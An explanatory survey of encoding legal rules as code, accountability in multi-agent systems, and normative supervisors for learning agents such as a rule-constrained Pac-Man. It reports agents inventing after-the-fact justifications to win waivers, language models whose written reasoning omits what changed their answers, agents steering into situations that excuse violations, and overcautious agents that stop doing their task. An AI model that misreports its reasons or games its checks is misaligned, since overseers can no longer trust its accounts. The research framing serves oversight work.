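Researchers have also used defeasible deontic logic to encode traffic rules, where such tests are especially useful because small choices can have large effects. For example, section 21453 requires a turning driver to yield to a vehicle that is an "immediate hazard". One coder might encode this as a vehicle within 30 metres, and another as a vehicle less than three seconds away.

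| Approaching vehicle | 30-metre rule | Three-second rule |
|---|---|---|
| Car, 40 metres away at 50 km/h (2.9 seconds) | May turn | Must yield |
| Tractor, 25 metres away at 15 km/h (6 seconds) | Must yield | May turn |

Both rules are defensible readings of the statute, but they give opposite verdicts in both cases. Experienced drivers or traffic police could say which verdicts they find sensible. If they disagreed with each other, this would show that the phrase leaves room for judgement and that neither coder had made a mistake.

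Comparing verdicts is also a better way to test rules drafted by language models than scoring their similarity to an expert's version. Models can draft rules in formal code much faster than people. By anecdotal accounts, a proficient human coder manages only four or five pages of legal text a day. If one lawyer's rules from the first week had been the answer key, the other two lawyers' rules would have scored 29 per cent at most, even after cleaning, so a low score may mean only that the model made different choices. A draft can also match nearly every line of the answer key and still omit the one word that a case depends on.

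A reviewer of such a draft could start by checking for the discrepancies seen in the human examples: a qualification left out, a duty encoded as a plain statement, an item missing from a list, or an unintended result when a fact is unknown. All of these can occur in code that runs without an error message.

### The objection from open texture

Better testing does not answer the more basic objection that the words of a legal rule don't settle every case. The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that general words in a rule have a core of clear cases and a fringe of doubtful ones, a feature he called open texture. A ban on vehicles in a park clearly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers roller skates or a child's toy car. Hart did not blame this only on bad drafting, because lawmakers can't foresee every situation. If they fix the meaning of each word in advance, they decide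 future cases without knowing what those cases will involve. Terms like "reasonable" leave the decision to somebody who knows the facts.

A programmer who replaces "immediate hazard" with a three-second threshold decides in advance what counts as a hazard, at every junction and in all weather, without any legal authority. Witt and colleagues accept that an encoded provision is "just one subjective interpretation of the law". The programmer can't ask an Australian federal court to confirm that interpretation, because these courts may rule only when someone's actual right, duty or liability is at stake.

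The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt, who led the COHUBICOL project, adds that a written law lets people contest how an official has interpreted it. Code fixes the interpretation beforehand, and the person affected may see only a result. Laurence Diver, another legal scholar, stresses that a program applies its rule at once, while a statute has no effect until somebody reads and applies it, and that person can hesitate, ask for reasons or refuse.

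Australia's "robodebt" system, an automated scheme for recovering overpaid welfare benefits, shows how much damage this can do, although it was not a product of LegalRuleML or Turnip. The system spread people's annual income evenly over the year and treated the result as what they had earned each fortnight. In the terms used here, this was a constitutive norm under which average income counted as actual income. It had no legal basis and was badly wrong for anyone with irregular work. According to Witt and colleagues, the government raised hundreds of thousands of erroneous debts, and a class action led to a settlement worth more than 1.8 billion Australian dollars. People could contest their debts only after the system had issued them.

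The critics also worry that governments may write future laws to be easy to encode, replacing discretion with strict categories even where discretion protects people. Witt and colleagues share this concern and argue that governments need to ask which rules they should encode at all.

### Partial encoding, human decisions and published readings

Supporters of encoded law can reply that it's enough to encode the provisions that are precise and self-contained, and leave the vague ones to people. Under the California rule, for example, a program can establish whether the light was red and whether the car stopped, even if it can't settle what an immediate hazard is.

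The participants in the copyright experiment encoded vague terms as atoms but put an asterisk in the description to show that a person had to decide whether the term applied. For "reporting news", one coder added a note telling the user to consult the relevant case law. A name such as "potential copyright infringement" can also show readers that the program has not decided the case.

This leaves the decision to a person but doesn't require them to give reasons. The asterisk is part of an optional description, and the program would still run if somebody entered "true" without looking at any case. Witt and colleagues want a more robust solution. A useful one would require the user to enter a name and a reason before the program continued, and store both with the derivation.

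Leaving a decision to a person also works much better in an office than at a junction, because a benefits officer can put a file aside and ask a lawyer. A car about to turn can't wait for advice, so it needs some test for "immediate hazard" that it can apply while driving. People can decide only beforehand, when they choose the test, or afterwards, when they review the turn.

The strongest reply for such an agent is to publish each interpretation with its version, author and reasons. Cristani, Governatori and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability by design*, observe that the process of turning a text into rules implicitly contains an explanation of the encoded passage. That explanation is lost if the coder keeps only the finished rules. Witt and colleagues stored their encodings on GitHub, which tracks every change to a file, and LegalRuleML has a field for alternatives where a rival reading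 can be recorded beside the official one.

A company's published reading of a rule may even be easier to contest than a human driver's. Human drivers also decide what counts as an immediate hazard, but they don't write down their criteria in advance and may not be able to state them afterwards. If a company has published a three-second rule, the pedestrian from the corner can argue that three seconds is too short and ask a court to disregard it. The court can easily do so if the encoded rule is used only to produce a report on the turn. If the rule has already triggered a fine or a debt, she has to get that reversed, as the people with robodebt notices did.

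A company has reason to keep its threshold private if a court might find it too generous. LegalRuleML would not oblige the company to disclose anything, because the standard's fields are optional, so a legislature or regulator would have to require publication.

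## From detecting a violation to answering for it, 2014 to 2026

If a company publishes its interpretation of "immediate hazard", the pedestrian can contest it, but she also needs someone who is obliged to answer her. A violation report can identify the car, the rule and the time without settling whether she may demand an explanation from the car's owner, its manufacturer or the engineer who chose the threshold. From about 2014, some researchers on software agents argued that a design should specify who must answer to whom, as well as the rules of conduct.

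### The right to ask

In *The Thing Itself Speaks*, Chopra and Singh (2014) treat accountability as a norm between two parties. The account-taker legitimately expects certain conduct from the account-giver and has standing to complain if the conduct falls short. Both must be "principals", meaning people or organisations. For example, if a nurse leaks a patient's records, the patient can hold the hospital to account.

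Her claim doesn't depend on finding out which nurse did it. Chopra and Singh therefore distinguish accountability from traceability, the ability to tell who performed an action, although computer scientists had often equated the two. Traceability helps, but they consider it neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability. They also separate accountability from punishment. In a later article, *Accountability as a Foundation for Requirements in Sociotechnical Systems*, they mention a nurse who saves a life in an emergency by giving a drug without authorisation. She has broken a norm and has to account for it, but she may deserve a reward.

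Each accountability requirement in their model has five parts: an account-giver, an account-taker, an organisation that recognises the requirement, a condition, and what must follow if the condition holds. For example, a buyer who has accepted the price and received the goods is accountable to the seller for paying. Who must account to whom depends on the type of norm. The account-giver is the party who must refrain under a prohibition, but the party who granted the authorisation under an authorisation. A factory owner who authorises a client to visit and then keeps the gate locked therefore owes the client an explanation. The permission to turn right on red, as the earlier derivations encode it, gives nobody such a duty.

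Chopra and Singh apply the model to an existing study of patient transfers in a 501-bed hospital. Emergency staff sometimes moved patients without telling the bed-assignment office, because that office could mark a free bed as dirty and so require immediate cleaning. A log of transfers would have shown that notices were missing, but not who owed them to whom. The model makes both the sending and the receiving department accountable for notifying the bed-assignment office. In another case, the records software did not alert nurses when a doctor ordered a transfer. The model makes the IT operator accountable to the hospital, because Chopra and Singh think software can't be accountable for anything.

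They don't claim that such requirements would prevent the problems, and they report no trial in the hospital. The model lets everybody know whom to ask, but it also needs a forum for complaints. *The Uses of Norms*, by Singh, Arrott and colleagues, describes a network for sharing ocean research equipment in which each participant's software tracks whether its owner and the others comply. A violation goes to the nearest organisation whose rules cover the parties, and that organisation can then act as the forum.

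### Accepting a goal before answering for it

An agent asked to account for a failure may reasonably object that it never agreed to the task. Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues (2018), in *Computational Accountability in MAS Organizations with ADOPT*, found this problem in JaCaMo, a platform for programming organisations of agents in multi-agent systems (MAS). An agent that took on a role in JaCaMo could later receive a goal for which it had no plan. If the goal wasn't achieved, it was hard to blame either the agent, which had never accepted the goal, or the organisation, which couldn't know what the agent was able to do.

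In their protocol, ADOPT, an agent first joins the organisation by taking on a role and then negotiates each goal with it. The agent becomes accountable for a goal only by accepting it. According to Cranefield and Oren, the group's principles also require that an agent know the powers of a role before adopting it, and allow the agent to specify the resources it needs for a goal. Baldoni and colleagues call the result accountability by design. They want to automate every part of holding agents to account except sanctions, which they consider too dependent on the domain.

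One of their examples shows how hard the rest is. Carol hires Bob to fill the cracks in her old walls and Alice to paint them white afterwards. Bob uses dark filler from a tin he has already opened, so Alice now needs twice as much paint as she planned. Alice made a promise she can't keep at the agreed cost. Carol organised the work without checking that the two jobs fitted together, and Bob chose the colour, though nobody had told him it mattered.

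Under the rule about resources, Alice could have asked for pale walls, and Carol could have accepted or refused. The rule is harsh if Alice didn't ask. Cranefield and Oren quote Baldoni and colleagues as saying that an agent that asks for too little is accountable for the failure, because it "declared an impossible goal possible". But Baldoni and colleagues also observe that people don't normally state conditions that hardly ever change, such as the colour of filler. An agent under this rule would have reason to list every condition it could think of, and Carol would probably stop reading the lists.

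### Inquiry, judgement and remedy

Cranefield and Oren think this approach suits agents that share a view of the task, where a sequence of events is a sufficient account. They are interested in agents with different owners and rules, which may need to question each other. Their process starts when somebody notices a failure or poor performance. An account, a debate and a judgement follow, much as in Bovens's definition, and the account-taker may also order a remedy.

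They illustrate this with an imaginary earthquake. A supply robot arrives hours late, and the injured people waiting for it are in much worse condition. The human operator asks the robot why it did not take the direct route. It replies that another robot was in the way, and that robot tells the operator it was rescuing casualties. The supply robot had then met an obstacle missing from its map. The operator asks why it did not request a new aerial survey. Its norms allowed this only if the mission had a priority above 5 and the map was at least a day old. The mission's priority was high enough, but the map was two hours old.

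The robot has therefore followed its norms, and a monitor would have no violation to report. The inquiry finds that the rule itself was bad. The operator lowers the age limit for maps to one hour, sends a large drone with the supplies, and orders more frequent mapping, which forces the mapping drones to postpone maintenance. Within days, several of them stop working. The operator's supervisor holds the operator to account, discovers that nobody consulted a maintenance technician, and makes that consultation compulsory.

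Cranefield and Oren list four types of remedy: redress, sanctions, compensation, and measures to prevent a repetition. The extra delivery is redress, and the new age limit is meant to prevent a repetition. Cranefield and Oren warn that each inquiry may add another rule until agents spend much of their time on procedure, and they think this has happened to university staff.

The inquiry also needed information that violation reports would not have contained. Cranefield and Oren propose that an agent keep a trace of each task, with the relevant state of the world at each decision, the options it considered, its choice and reasons, and the results. They accept that there may be no provably correct amount to store.

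Unlike Chopra and Singh, they let software agents be account-givers. The two views are compatible if the robot answers the questions and adopts the better rule, while an organisation pays any compensation.

### A robot that answers in terms of its rules

The debating phase needs agents that can answer "why". Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions*, describe a robot that does this for a small shopping task. Its user wants a pair of glasses and a watch, but the robot has money for only one of them. It has two rules, written in a logic of time in which **G** means "always" and **F** means "eventually":

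- **G** ¬(leave ∧ holding(o) ∧ ¬bought(o)): never leave the shop holding an object o that you haven't bought.
- **F** (leave ∧ holding(o)): leave the shop holding every object o.

The cost of breaking a rule is the number of objects for which it fails. The first rule has a higher priority, so no number of wanted objects can justify a theft. (Where two rules have the same priority, the robot trades them off by weight.)

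| Course of action | Objects stolen | Objects left behind | Compared with what the robot did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the glasses and leave | 0 | 1 | This is what it did |
| Buy the watch and leave | 0 | 1 | Equally good |
| Buy the watch and steal the glasses | 1 | 0 | Worse |
| Leave with nothing | 0 | 2 | Worse |

When a user asks why something happened, the program first checks that the event did happen and was avoidable. It then constructs an alternative course of action that avoids the event and compares the costs. When asked why it didn't leave with everything, the robot answers that it could have, but only by breaking a more important rule. If the user asks how, the robot explains that it would have had to steal the glasses. When asked why it bought the glasses, the robot says that it could have avoided this without breaking a more important rule. This answer is useful because it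 shows that the rules did not determine the choice between the glasses and the watch.

The program assumes that the robot always acts in the best way its rules allow, so it never checks whether the alternative would have been better. A user therefore could not discover a planning mistake by asking questions, although finding mistakes is one of the main purposes of an inquiry. The method also assumes an environment without chance events, and Kasenberg and colleagues leave open how a robot should explain a bad outcome that was partly due to chance.

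A companion paper by Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019), *Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors*, describes a robot whose rules the user can change by talking. Saying "you must not leave the store" adds a norm, and "you may leave the store" removes it. The user can also ask the robot to suppose that it didn't have to leave with everything. The robot answers that it would then have walked out with nothing and broken no rules. If the user says "make it so", the robot adopts the supposed change.

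Hypothetically removing a rule is a good way to find out what difference it makes, but adding one is more likely to make the record misleading. In the paper's example, the robot has already left the shop when the user forbids it to leave. It then lists the rule against leaving among those it broke, although the rule did not exist when it left. An auditor who saw only that answer would conclude that the robot had disobeyed. The answer needs the date of each norm, as the verdict on the right turn did. Kasenberg and colleagues also note that malicious users should not be able to add or remove norms at will, and suggest making some moral norms impossible to remove.

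### What readers thought of the explanations

Kasenberg and colleagues tested the explanations on 89 people recruited through Amazon's crowdwork site Mechanical Turk. Each participant read five transcripts with one of three types of explanation:

- the robot's full answers in ordinary English
- short, vague answers such as "The alternative would have broken more important rules"
- answers with the full content, but with the logical formulas translated almost word for word

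Participants rated on a five-point scale whether they understood what the robot was trying to communicate and how it made decisions, and whether they trusted its ability to obey norms "in a principled way". The full English answers scored higher than both the literal translations and the vague answers on the two questions about understanding. On trust, they scored significantly higher than the literal translations (p = .004) but not significantly higher than the vague answers (p = .060). The paper still concludes that the study confirmed its hypothesis that the full answers would earn more trust than either alternative.

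The comparison with the literal translations is the most relevant to derivations, because only the wording differed. It suggests that a correct derivation in poor English will not help an affected person much. But participants only reported that they understood the robot. Nobody asked them to predict what it would do in a new situation. All the explanations were also true, so the study can't show whether people would trust a false one less.

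*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) also compares explanations of different lengths, for agents programmed in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions. Participants read six scenarios, some about a robot making pancakes, and rated their preference between a full explanation and a contrastive one, which explains why the agent did one thing instead of another. They also rated their trust in the system. Both ratings matter to a designer, but a forum needs to know whether an explanation is accurate, and people may well prefer an inaccurate one.

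### Four kinds of disobedience

An agent that can give reasons for its actions can also say why it broke a rule, and the response to the violation should presumably depend on those reasons. Slavkovik and colleagues distinguish four types of intentional violation and propose a different response to each.

| Type | Example | What the agent can offer | Attitude to being seen | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
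| Direct disobedience | A driverless taxi speeds to arrive sooner | No justification | Prefers to hide it | Sanction, and an audit that may improve monitoring |
| Justified exception | The taxi speeds because its passenger is in a medical emergency | A justification | Indifferent | Waiver of the sanction |
| Civil disobedience | Activists post banned images of breasts because the ban also affects health videos | An explanation of why the rule should change | Wants to be seen and accepts the sanction | Sanction, and a signal to those who can reform the rule |
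| Trolling | A car always speeds because its owner wants to show that the law doesn't apply to the rich | Nothing | Wants to be seen and sanctioned | Sanction, with no influence on reform of the rule |

Slavkovik and colleagues sort the reasons for a violation into justifications, excuses and explanations. A justification is a reason why the agent should not be sanctioned. An excuse is a claim that obeying was outside the agent's control. Excuses apply to unintentional violations, which get a milder response. An explanation clarifies how the violation came about. They also mention an earlier classification of excuses, in which one kind concerns what counts as what. A skater in the park who didn't think roller skates counted as a vehicle would have an excuse of this kind.

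Their design keeps the norms separate from an enforcement policy, which sets the sanctions and decides what arguments the institution accepts as justification. An accepted justification waives the sanction but leaves the breach on record. The exception for right turns on red instead cancels the ban, so there is no breach to record. The waiver seems better for a rare event like a medical emergency, because somebody can later count how often taxis have claimed one.

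### The speeding taxi with and without an emergency

Suppose the taxi does 70 in a zone with a limit of 50 km/h. The road is dry and empty. The process would run like this:

1. The system opens a case with the time, the place, the evidence, and any account and argument that the taxi offers.
2. It establishes that the limit applied and that the taxi broke it. The empty road makes no difference.
3. If the taxi's reason is missing or inconsistent with the rest, the system tries to complete the record and stores the grounds for any change.
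4. It considers a waiver, which requires that the taxi has offered a justification, that the justification passes a check against the evidence, and that the enforcement policy permits a waiver for this breach.
5. If there is no waiver, it looks for a valid excuse, then for signs of civil disobedience, and then for signs of trolling. Anything left over counts as direct disobedience.

The taxi in a hurry has no justification, so its case reaches the last step. It also has no excuse, protest or boast to offer, and the system sanctions it for direct disobedience. The taxi with the sick passenger offers a justification at step 4. If the check succeeds and the policy allows it, the case ends with the status "breached, waived".

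If the emergency is real but the policy doesn't permit waivers for speeding, the system oddly classifies the case as direct disobedience, the same type as the taxi in a hurry. This happens because the case goes on to step 5, where a justification matches none of the other types. The case record still includes the justification, but statistics by type would not show it.

Slavkovik and colleagues did not test the scheme. They argue that a toy system for a narrow domain would have taught them no more about the scheme's weaknesses than conceptual analysis did. That may be true of the categories, but a trial could have shown whether several people would sort the same cases in the same way. Such agreement was far from certain when three lawyers encoded the same copyright law. Slavkovik and colleagues also assume that the institution makes no mistakes, and they leave the right to contest its decisions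 to future work.

### When the agent supplies the reason

The waiver depends on a reason supplied by the agent requesting it. At a minimum, the check requires the reason to be relevant to the breach, consistent with the recorded account, and not contradicted by reliable evidence. If the taxi reports that its passenger had chest pains, and the passenger has left without giving a name, there may be no evidence to contradict the report, in which case it would pass the check.

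Slavkovik and colleagues also write that a justification must be grounded in the process that led to the decision. The minimal check doesn't test this and could hardly do so, because they assume that the institution knows nothing about how the agent works internally. So a reason the taxi made up after the event can pass as easily as the real one.

Agents could also learn to make up the right reason. In the paper's model, an agent deciding whether to obey weighs the expected sanction among other considerations, and it knows that the institution treats different kinds of disobedience differently. Such an agent might also choose its stated reason with the sanction in mind. For example, a troll who adds a few words of protest and offers to accept the fine might pass for a civil disobedient and get a hearing on reform.

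A related risk appears in *Socially Intelligent Genetic Agents for the Emergence of Explicit Norms* (2022), where software agents decide whether a phone should ring. If Alice's phone rings during a meeting, other people's agents may sanction hers, but her agent can explain its decision by giving the norms behind it, such as always ringing for an urgent call. If another agent rejects the explanation, it sanctions Alice, and her agent adjusts the value it gives to each norm. The explanation here comes from the norms that produced the decision. If an agent could choose its explanations separately, it could learn from the same sanctions which explanations people accept, true or not.

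Language models produce their explanations separately from much of what influences their answers. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, tested this by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning in about 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. A forum that read only the written reasoning would therefore usually have missed what changed the answer. Newer models have replaced both, so the rates may be different now, and a hint in an exam question is very different from a traffic violation.

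### What an independent record can check

For the taxi, there are two separate questions: whether the passenger had an emergency, and whether the taxi sped because of it.

Records that the taxi doesn't control can often settle whether there was an emergency. A hospital may have admitted the passenger a few minutes later, or somebody may have called an ambulance. The booking system may show when the destination changed from a hotel to a hospital. If the change came after the taxi reached 70, the justification covers at most the rest of the journey.

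The cause is harder to establish. One test is to look at the same taxi's other journeys. If it regularly does 70 on that road at night with healthy passengers, the emergency probably made no difference. Another is to rerun the taxi's software on the recorded journey with the emergency removed. If the taxi still speeds, its stated reason is wrong or at least incomplete. Chen and colleagues did roughly this with their hints, and Kasenberg and colleagues' robot does something similar when a user asks it to suppose that a rule is gone. The rerun requires the exact version of the software and all its inputs, and several runs if the software's choices are partly random.

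A reason that the taxi stored before it accelerated is also better evidence than one it gave after the complaint, provided that nobody could alter the log, because the taxi could not have adapted the stored reason to later questions. That reason could still have been false from the start, so the tests on other journeys and on the rerun remain necessary.

An enforcement policy has to state whether a waiver requires only a real emergency or also proof that the emergency caused the speeding. The emergency alone might be enough for a single fine, since the passenger needed to reach the hospital quickly whatever made the taxi speed. A regulator that licenses the whole fleet would also want to know the cause, because a taxi that speeds on every empty road will do so even when nobody on board is ill.

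## Supervisors and violation reports for agents that learn, 2021 to 2026

The taxi could make up its reason for speeding because it reported on its own actions. A record is harder to tailor if a separate program writes it, such as the normative supervisor that checks a learning agent's actions. The supervisor could not have shown why the taxi sped, but its record does not depend on the agent's own report.

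In *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues tested the supervisor on an agent that had learned to play Pac-Man. Pac-Man moves through a maze of 20 by 11 cells and collects 97 food pellets, while a blue ghost and an orange ghost wander at random. Touching a ghost normally loses the game, but after Pac-Man eats one of two power pellets, the ghosts are "scared" for a while and it can eat them for 200 points each.

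The "vegan" norm base forbids eating ghosts, which lowers the highest possible score from 2,170 to 1,370. A "vegetarian" norm base forbids eating only the blue ghost. Both norms conflict with the behaviour the agent has learned, and the conflict is easy to measure, though neither norm has moral weight.

### How the supervisor checks a move

Suppose Pac-Man is at column 2, row 3 of the maze, and a scared ghost is two cells to the north, at column 2, row 5. Before each move, the following happens:

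1. The supervisor translates the state of the game into facts: the two positions, and that the ghost is scared.
2. It adds the constitutive norms that matter in this position. Here the ghost counts as "in range to the north", because it is one step from the cell that Pac-Man would enter.
3. A theorem prover for defeasible deontic logic derives the prohibitions. Pac-Man must not eat ghosts, and moving north with a scared ghost in range counts as eating it, so Pac-Man must not move north.
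4. The supervisor removes "north" from the list of possible moves.
5. The agent takes whichever remaining move has the highest learned value.

The ghost might have moved away, which would have made moving north harmless. But under the norm base, any move that could lead to eating a ghost counts as eating it. Somebody chose this constitutive norm, like the one-metre limit for the car, and a less cautious definition would have permitted the move.

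### Choosing between forbidden moves

Sometimes every possible move is forbidden. The supervisor then looks for the "lesser evil". It takes each move in turn, assumes that this move is obligatory, and runs the theorem prover again. The prover's log shows which rules applied and which were defeated by the assumption, and the supervisor calculates

score = number of norms applied − number of norms defeated.

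As a simplified example, suppose Pac-Man is in a corridor with a scared blue ghost in the next cell to the east and a scared orange ghost in the next cell to the west. Four prohibitions apply: one on moving east, one on moving west, and two on standing still, one for each ghost, because either could move onto Pac-Man's cell.

| Move | Prohibitions applied | Prohibitions defeated | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
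| East | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| West | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Stop | 2 | 2 | 0 |

East and west tie for the highest score, so the supervisor passes both to the agent, which picks the one with the higher learned value. The idea comes from Kumārila, a seventh-century Indian philosopher who resolved conflicts between commands in the Vedas by preferring the one that conflicted with the fewest others.

Counting violations works in Pac-Man because all the prohibitions are about equally serious. On a road, hitting a pedestrian and crossing a white line would count equally. The score also depends on how somebody happened to write the rules. One of the lawyers who encoded the Australian Copyright Act might write as two rules what another wrote as one, and the same breach would then count twice.

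### What a violation report contains

Whenever the supervisor finds no compliant move, it stores a report. In the 2021 version, the report is a file with a timestamp and the state of the game. The 2022 version includes a list of the possible moves. Such a list was trivial for Bruno's unpaid traffic charge, but here a reader can use it to check that every move was forbidden.

A report can also be replayed under different norms. Neufeld and colleagues did this in 2022 with a stored case in which one scared ghost was directly east of Pac-Man and another was around a corner to the northwest. They added a contrary-to-duty obligation that if Pac-Man does eat a ghost, it must do so while standing still. The supervisor now recommended only "stop", because moving east or west would have broken two norms instead of one. An investigator could use the same method to find out whether a proposed rule would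 have changed the outcome of an accident.

The supervisor bases its report on what the possible moves count as, not on what happens next. If the ghost moves away at the last moment, the report still records a violation, even though Pac-Man has eaten nothing.

### The results in Pac-Man

The 2021 tests used batches of 100 games. An agent that had learned to hunt scared ghosts ate on average 0.89 blue and 0.81 orange ghosts per game. With the supervisor and the vegan norm base it ate none, and its share of games won rose from 87 to 92 per cent. In 2022 the researchers trained the agent for longer and ran batches of 1,000 games. These are the results for the ghost-hunting agent:

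| Norm base | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts per game | Orange ghosts per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 1,607.6 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Vegan | 90.7% | 1,209.9 | 0.023 | 0.02 |
| Vegetarian | 89.3% | 1,343.8 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| Vegetarian, with the "danger" norm | 90.1% | 1,361.1 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| Vegan, power pellets off limits | 13.9% | 28.4 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Vegan, areas around power pellets off limits | 0% | −175.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

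Under the vegan norm base, the agent ate 43 ghosts in 1,000 games, down from about 1,740, and won almost as often. The longer run did not reproduce the perfect result from 100 games in 2021, so that result was weaker evidence than it had seemed.

The reports showed why Pac-Man still ate some ghosts. In almost every case, he was trapped between two scared ghosts. The only exception in 2,000 games was a dead end with a ghost blocking the way out. Neufeld and colleagues then proved that these are the only situations in which vegan Pac-Man has no compliant move. If at least three directions are open, two ghosts can't block them all. An auditor could therefore check each report against a complete list of legitimate excuses, which would hardly be possible for driving on real roads.

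The checks were fast on a laptop, where the theorem prover took 1.1 milliseconds on average and 97 at most, and the search for a lesser evil averaged 45.6 milliseconds. But the theory rarely had more than 50 rules, and the researchers expect the method to scale poorly to applications that process large amounts of data very quickly.

### How a report led to a new norm

In the 2021 test of the vegetarian norm base, Pac-Man ate one blue ghost in 100 games. The researchers used the records to identify four points in the maze where the agent might be unable to comply. They then added a norm, "Pac-Man must not enter danger", with constitutive norms that define these points as dangerous when a ghost is near. Pac-Man ate no blue ghosts in the next 100 games.

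A fall from one ghost to none could easily be due to chance. In the larger tests of 2022, the agent ate no blue ghosts in 1,000 games even without the danger norm. The researchers attributed this to the additional training. The dead end contains no food, for example, so a good player doesn't need to go there. The tests therefore don't show that the new norm prevented anything, but it did no harm and may be worth having as a guarantee.

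The worse player was better at exposing gaps in the norm base. A well-trained agent may rarely reach the situations in which its norms fail, so its clean record is little evidence of whether the norms are adequate. Neufeld and colleagues therefore recommend preliminary tests with a poorly performing agent. A company that gave a regulator only the logs of its finished product would omit the logs that reveal more about gaps in the norms.

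### A ghost eaten with no norm violated

The records also showed an accident that the rules did not cover. If Pac-Man and the blue ghost move into the cell with a power pellet at the same time, the game makes the ghosts scared as soon as Pac-Man has moved and then works out who eats whom, so Pac-Man eats the ghost. The supervisor allowed the move because it checked beforehand, when the ghost was not yet scared and moving there did not count as eating it.

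In their 2021 paper, the researchers called this case a violation that the agent could not recognise, but in their 2022 paper they wrote that it does not, "strictly speaking", violate any norm in the norm base. Both descriptions are defensible because they refer to different rules. Pac-Man broke the English rule, "do not eat the blue ghost", but not the encoded version, which applied only if the ghost was already scared. Similarly, the car that rolled through a red light without stopping broke the rule as people would ordinarily understand it, but not as encoded in Neufeld's four traffic rules.

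The 2022 paper compares the accident to a case in which an agent commits to an action it believes is acceptable and circumstances then change. This comparison is too generous, because anybody who knows the game could have predicted that eating a power pellet would make the ghosts scared. The encoder could have added a constitutive norm under which moving onto a power pellet with a ghost in range counts as eating the ghost. If anyone is accountable for the accident, it is the person who wrote the definition of eating.

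They would also have trouble finding out from the violation reports. The supervisor stores a report only if no compliant move is available, and here the move counted as compliant. A record of outcomes that does not depend on the norm base, such as the game's count of ghosts eaten, exposes the accident. If that count is higher than the reports account for, the rules are missing something.

### Too much caution, and a permission that backfired

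The last two rows of the results come from attempts to rule out violations completely. If Pac-Man never eats a power pellet, the ghosts are never scared and it can't eat them. The researchers first declared the cells with power pellets dangerous, and then areas of 3 by 4 cells around them. In both tests, Pac-Man ate no ghosts in 1,000 games. But in the second test it lost every game, because the larger areas also contained food it needed to win.

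With only the power pellets off limits, the agent could still win, but it won just 13.9 per cent of games. The banned cells created new places where the ghosts could trap it. Its learned policy also did not take the ban into account, so it kept favouring the forbidden direction. The supervisor kept removing that option, and the second-best move was sometimes to stand still until a ghost arrived. Like the car with the automatic cut-out, the agent stopped doing its job, but no violation report would show this because there were no violations.

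Two further norm bases gave Pac-Man a strong permission after its first violation. Once it had eaten a ghost, the first let it eat any ghost for the rest of the game, and the second let it eat ghosts of the same colour. In 1,000 games with each, the first led to 55 violations and 97 ghosts eaten, and the second to 57 violations and 68 ghosts eaten. Neufeld and colleagues think the agent learned from the extra points it collected after a violation and got trapped more often as a result. They suggest withholding rewards that result from a violation.

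The difference from the 43 ghosts eaten under the plain vegan norm is small enough that it could be chance. If the explanation is right, though, the reports have a weakness. Each one would correctly show that Pac-Man had no lawful move left, so each violation would look excusable. An auditor could find out that the agent had been getting itself into these situations only by comparing how often they occurred under different norm bases, or by looking at the moves that led up to them.

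### Norms as training penalties

Both problems arise because the agent learns without the norms and meets them only when the supervisor blocks a move. Neufeld therefore used the supervisor during training as well, in a method called norm-guided reinforcement learning. For an action a in state s, the agent receives a second reward in addition to its points:

- R(s, a) = −1 if the theorem prover derives that a is forbidden in s
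- R(s, a) = 0 otherwise

The agent learns to estimate the future total of each reward separately. In one version, it first keeps only the actions with the best estimate for the norms, then chooses the one among them with the best estimate for points. The size of the penalty then makes no difference, because doubling every penalty also doubles every expected penalty total and leaves the order of the actions unchanged.

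Neufeld tested this in a small maze with one ghost. The norm required Pac-Man to be "benevolent". Under two constitutive norms, eating the blue ghost counts as eating a person, and eating a person counts as not being benevolent.

| Training | Supervisor during play | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points only | No | 68.5% | 441.7 | 0.851 |
| Points and norms | No | 82.0% | 433.7 | 0.142 |
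| Points only | Yes | 46.6% | 25.2 | 0.0 |
| Points and norms | Yes | 86.3% | 448.2 | 0.001 |

Training alone removed most violations, but the agent still ate 142 ghosts in 1,000 games. The supervisor alone removed all violations but ruined the agent's play. Combining the two worked best. Neufeld's explanation is that a car that has learned about a private road plans a route around it, while a car with only a supervisor drives up to the road and has to turn back. The single ghost eaten in the last test was due to the same kind of power-pellet accident as before.

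In the larger maze, the agent that put the norms strictly first stayed in its starting position, where it could not violate any of them. A version that traded norms off against points played normally but failed to learn a permission. When Neufeld allowed Pac-Man to eat the blue ghost, the agent kept avoiding both ghosts, because its description of the maze contained only the number of ghosts nearby, not their colours. After Neufeld added the colours, it ate blue ghosts freely but also ate 20 forbidden orange ones in 1,000 games. A theorem prover applies a new permission at once, but a learning agent can learn only the distinctions present in its inputs, and may learn them imperfectly.

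### Counting violations

A penalty of −1 for any forbidden action also gives the agent no reason to limit the damage once it can't comply. Neufeld (2024), in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, shows this with a game in which a merchant gathers wood and ore and carries them to a market through country with bandits. The merchant must stay out of dangerous areas. If bandits attack it in one, it must negotiate, and handing over its goods counts as negotiating.

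The only route to the market leads through one dangerous area. A merchant agent trained with the simple penalty fought the bandits there. It was breaking the first norm whether it fought or handed over the goods, so the penalty was −1 either way, and fighting let it keep the goods.

Neufeld's solution is to count violations, one for each obligation that the theorem prover can derive when it cannot also derive that the agent fulfils it. Fighting has two violations and handing over the goods has one. The agent compares actions first by the long-term estimates for the norms, then by the number of immediate violations, and finally by points. With this change, it gave up its goods.

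The new definition also fixes how the supervisor queries the theorem prover. The earlier versions looked for a proof that the action itself was forbidden, a method that would have banned every right turn on red under the three-rule encoding. That method fails for obligations too, because if singing also counts as negotiating, the merchant has two ways to fulfil its duty, and the method can't express this without making each both obligatory and forbidden. The new version adds the action to the facts and looks for unfulfilled obligations, as the red-light derivations did.

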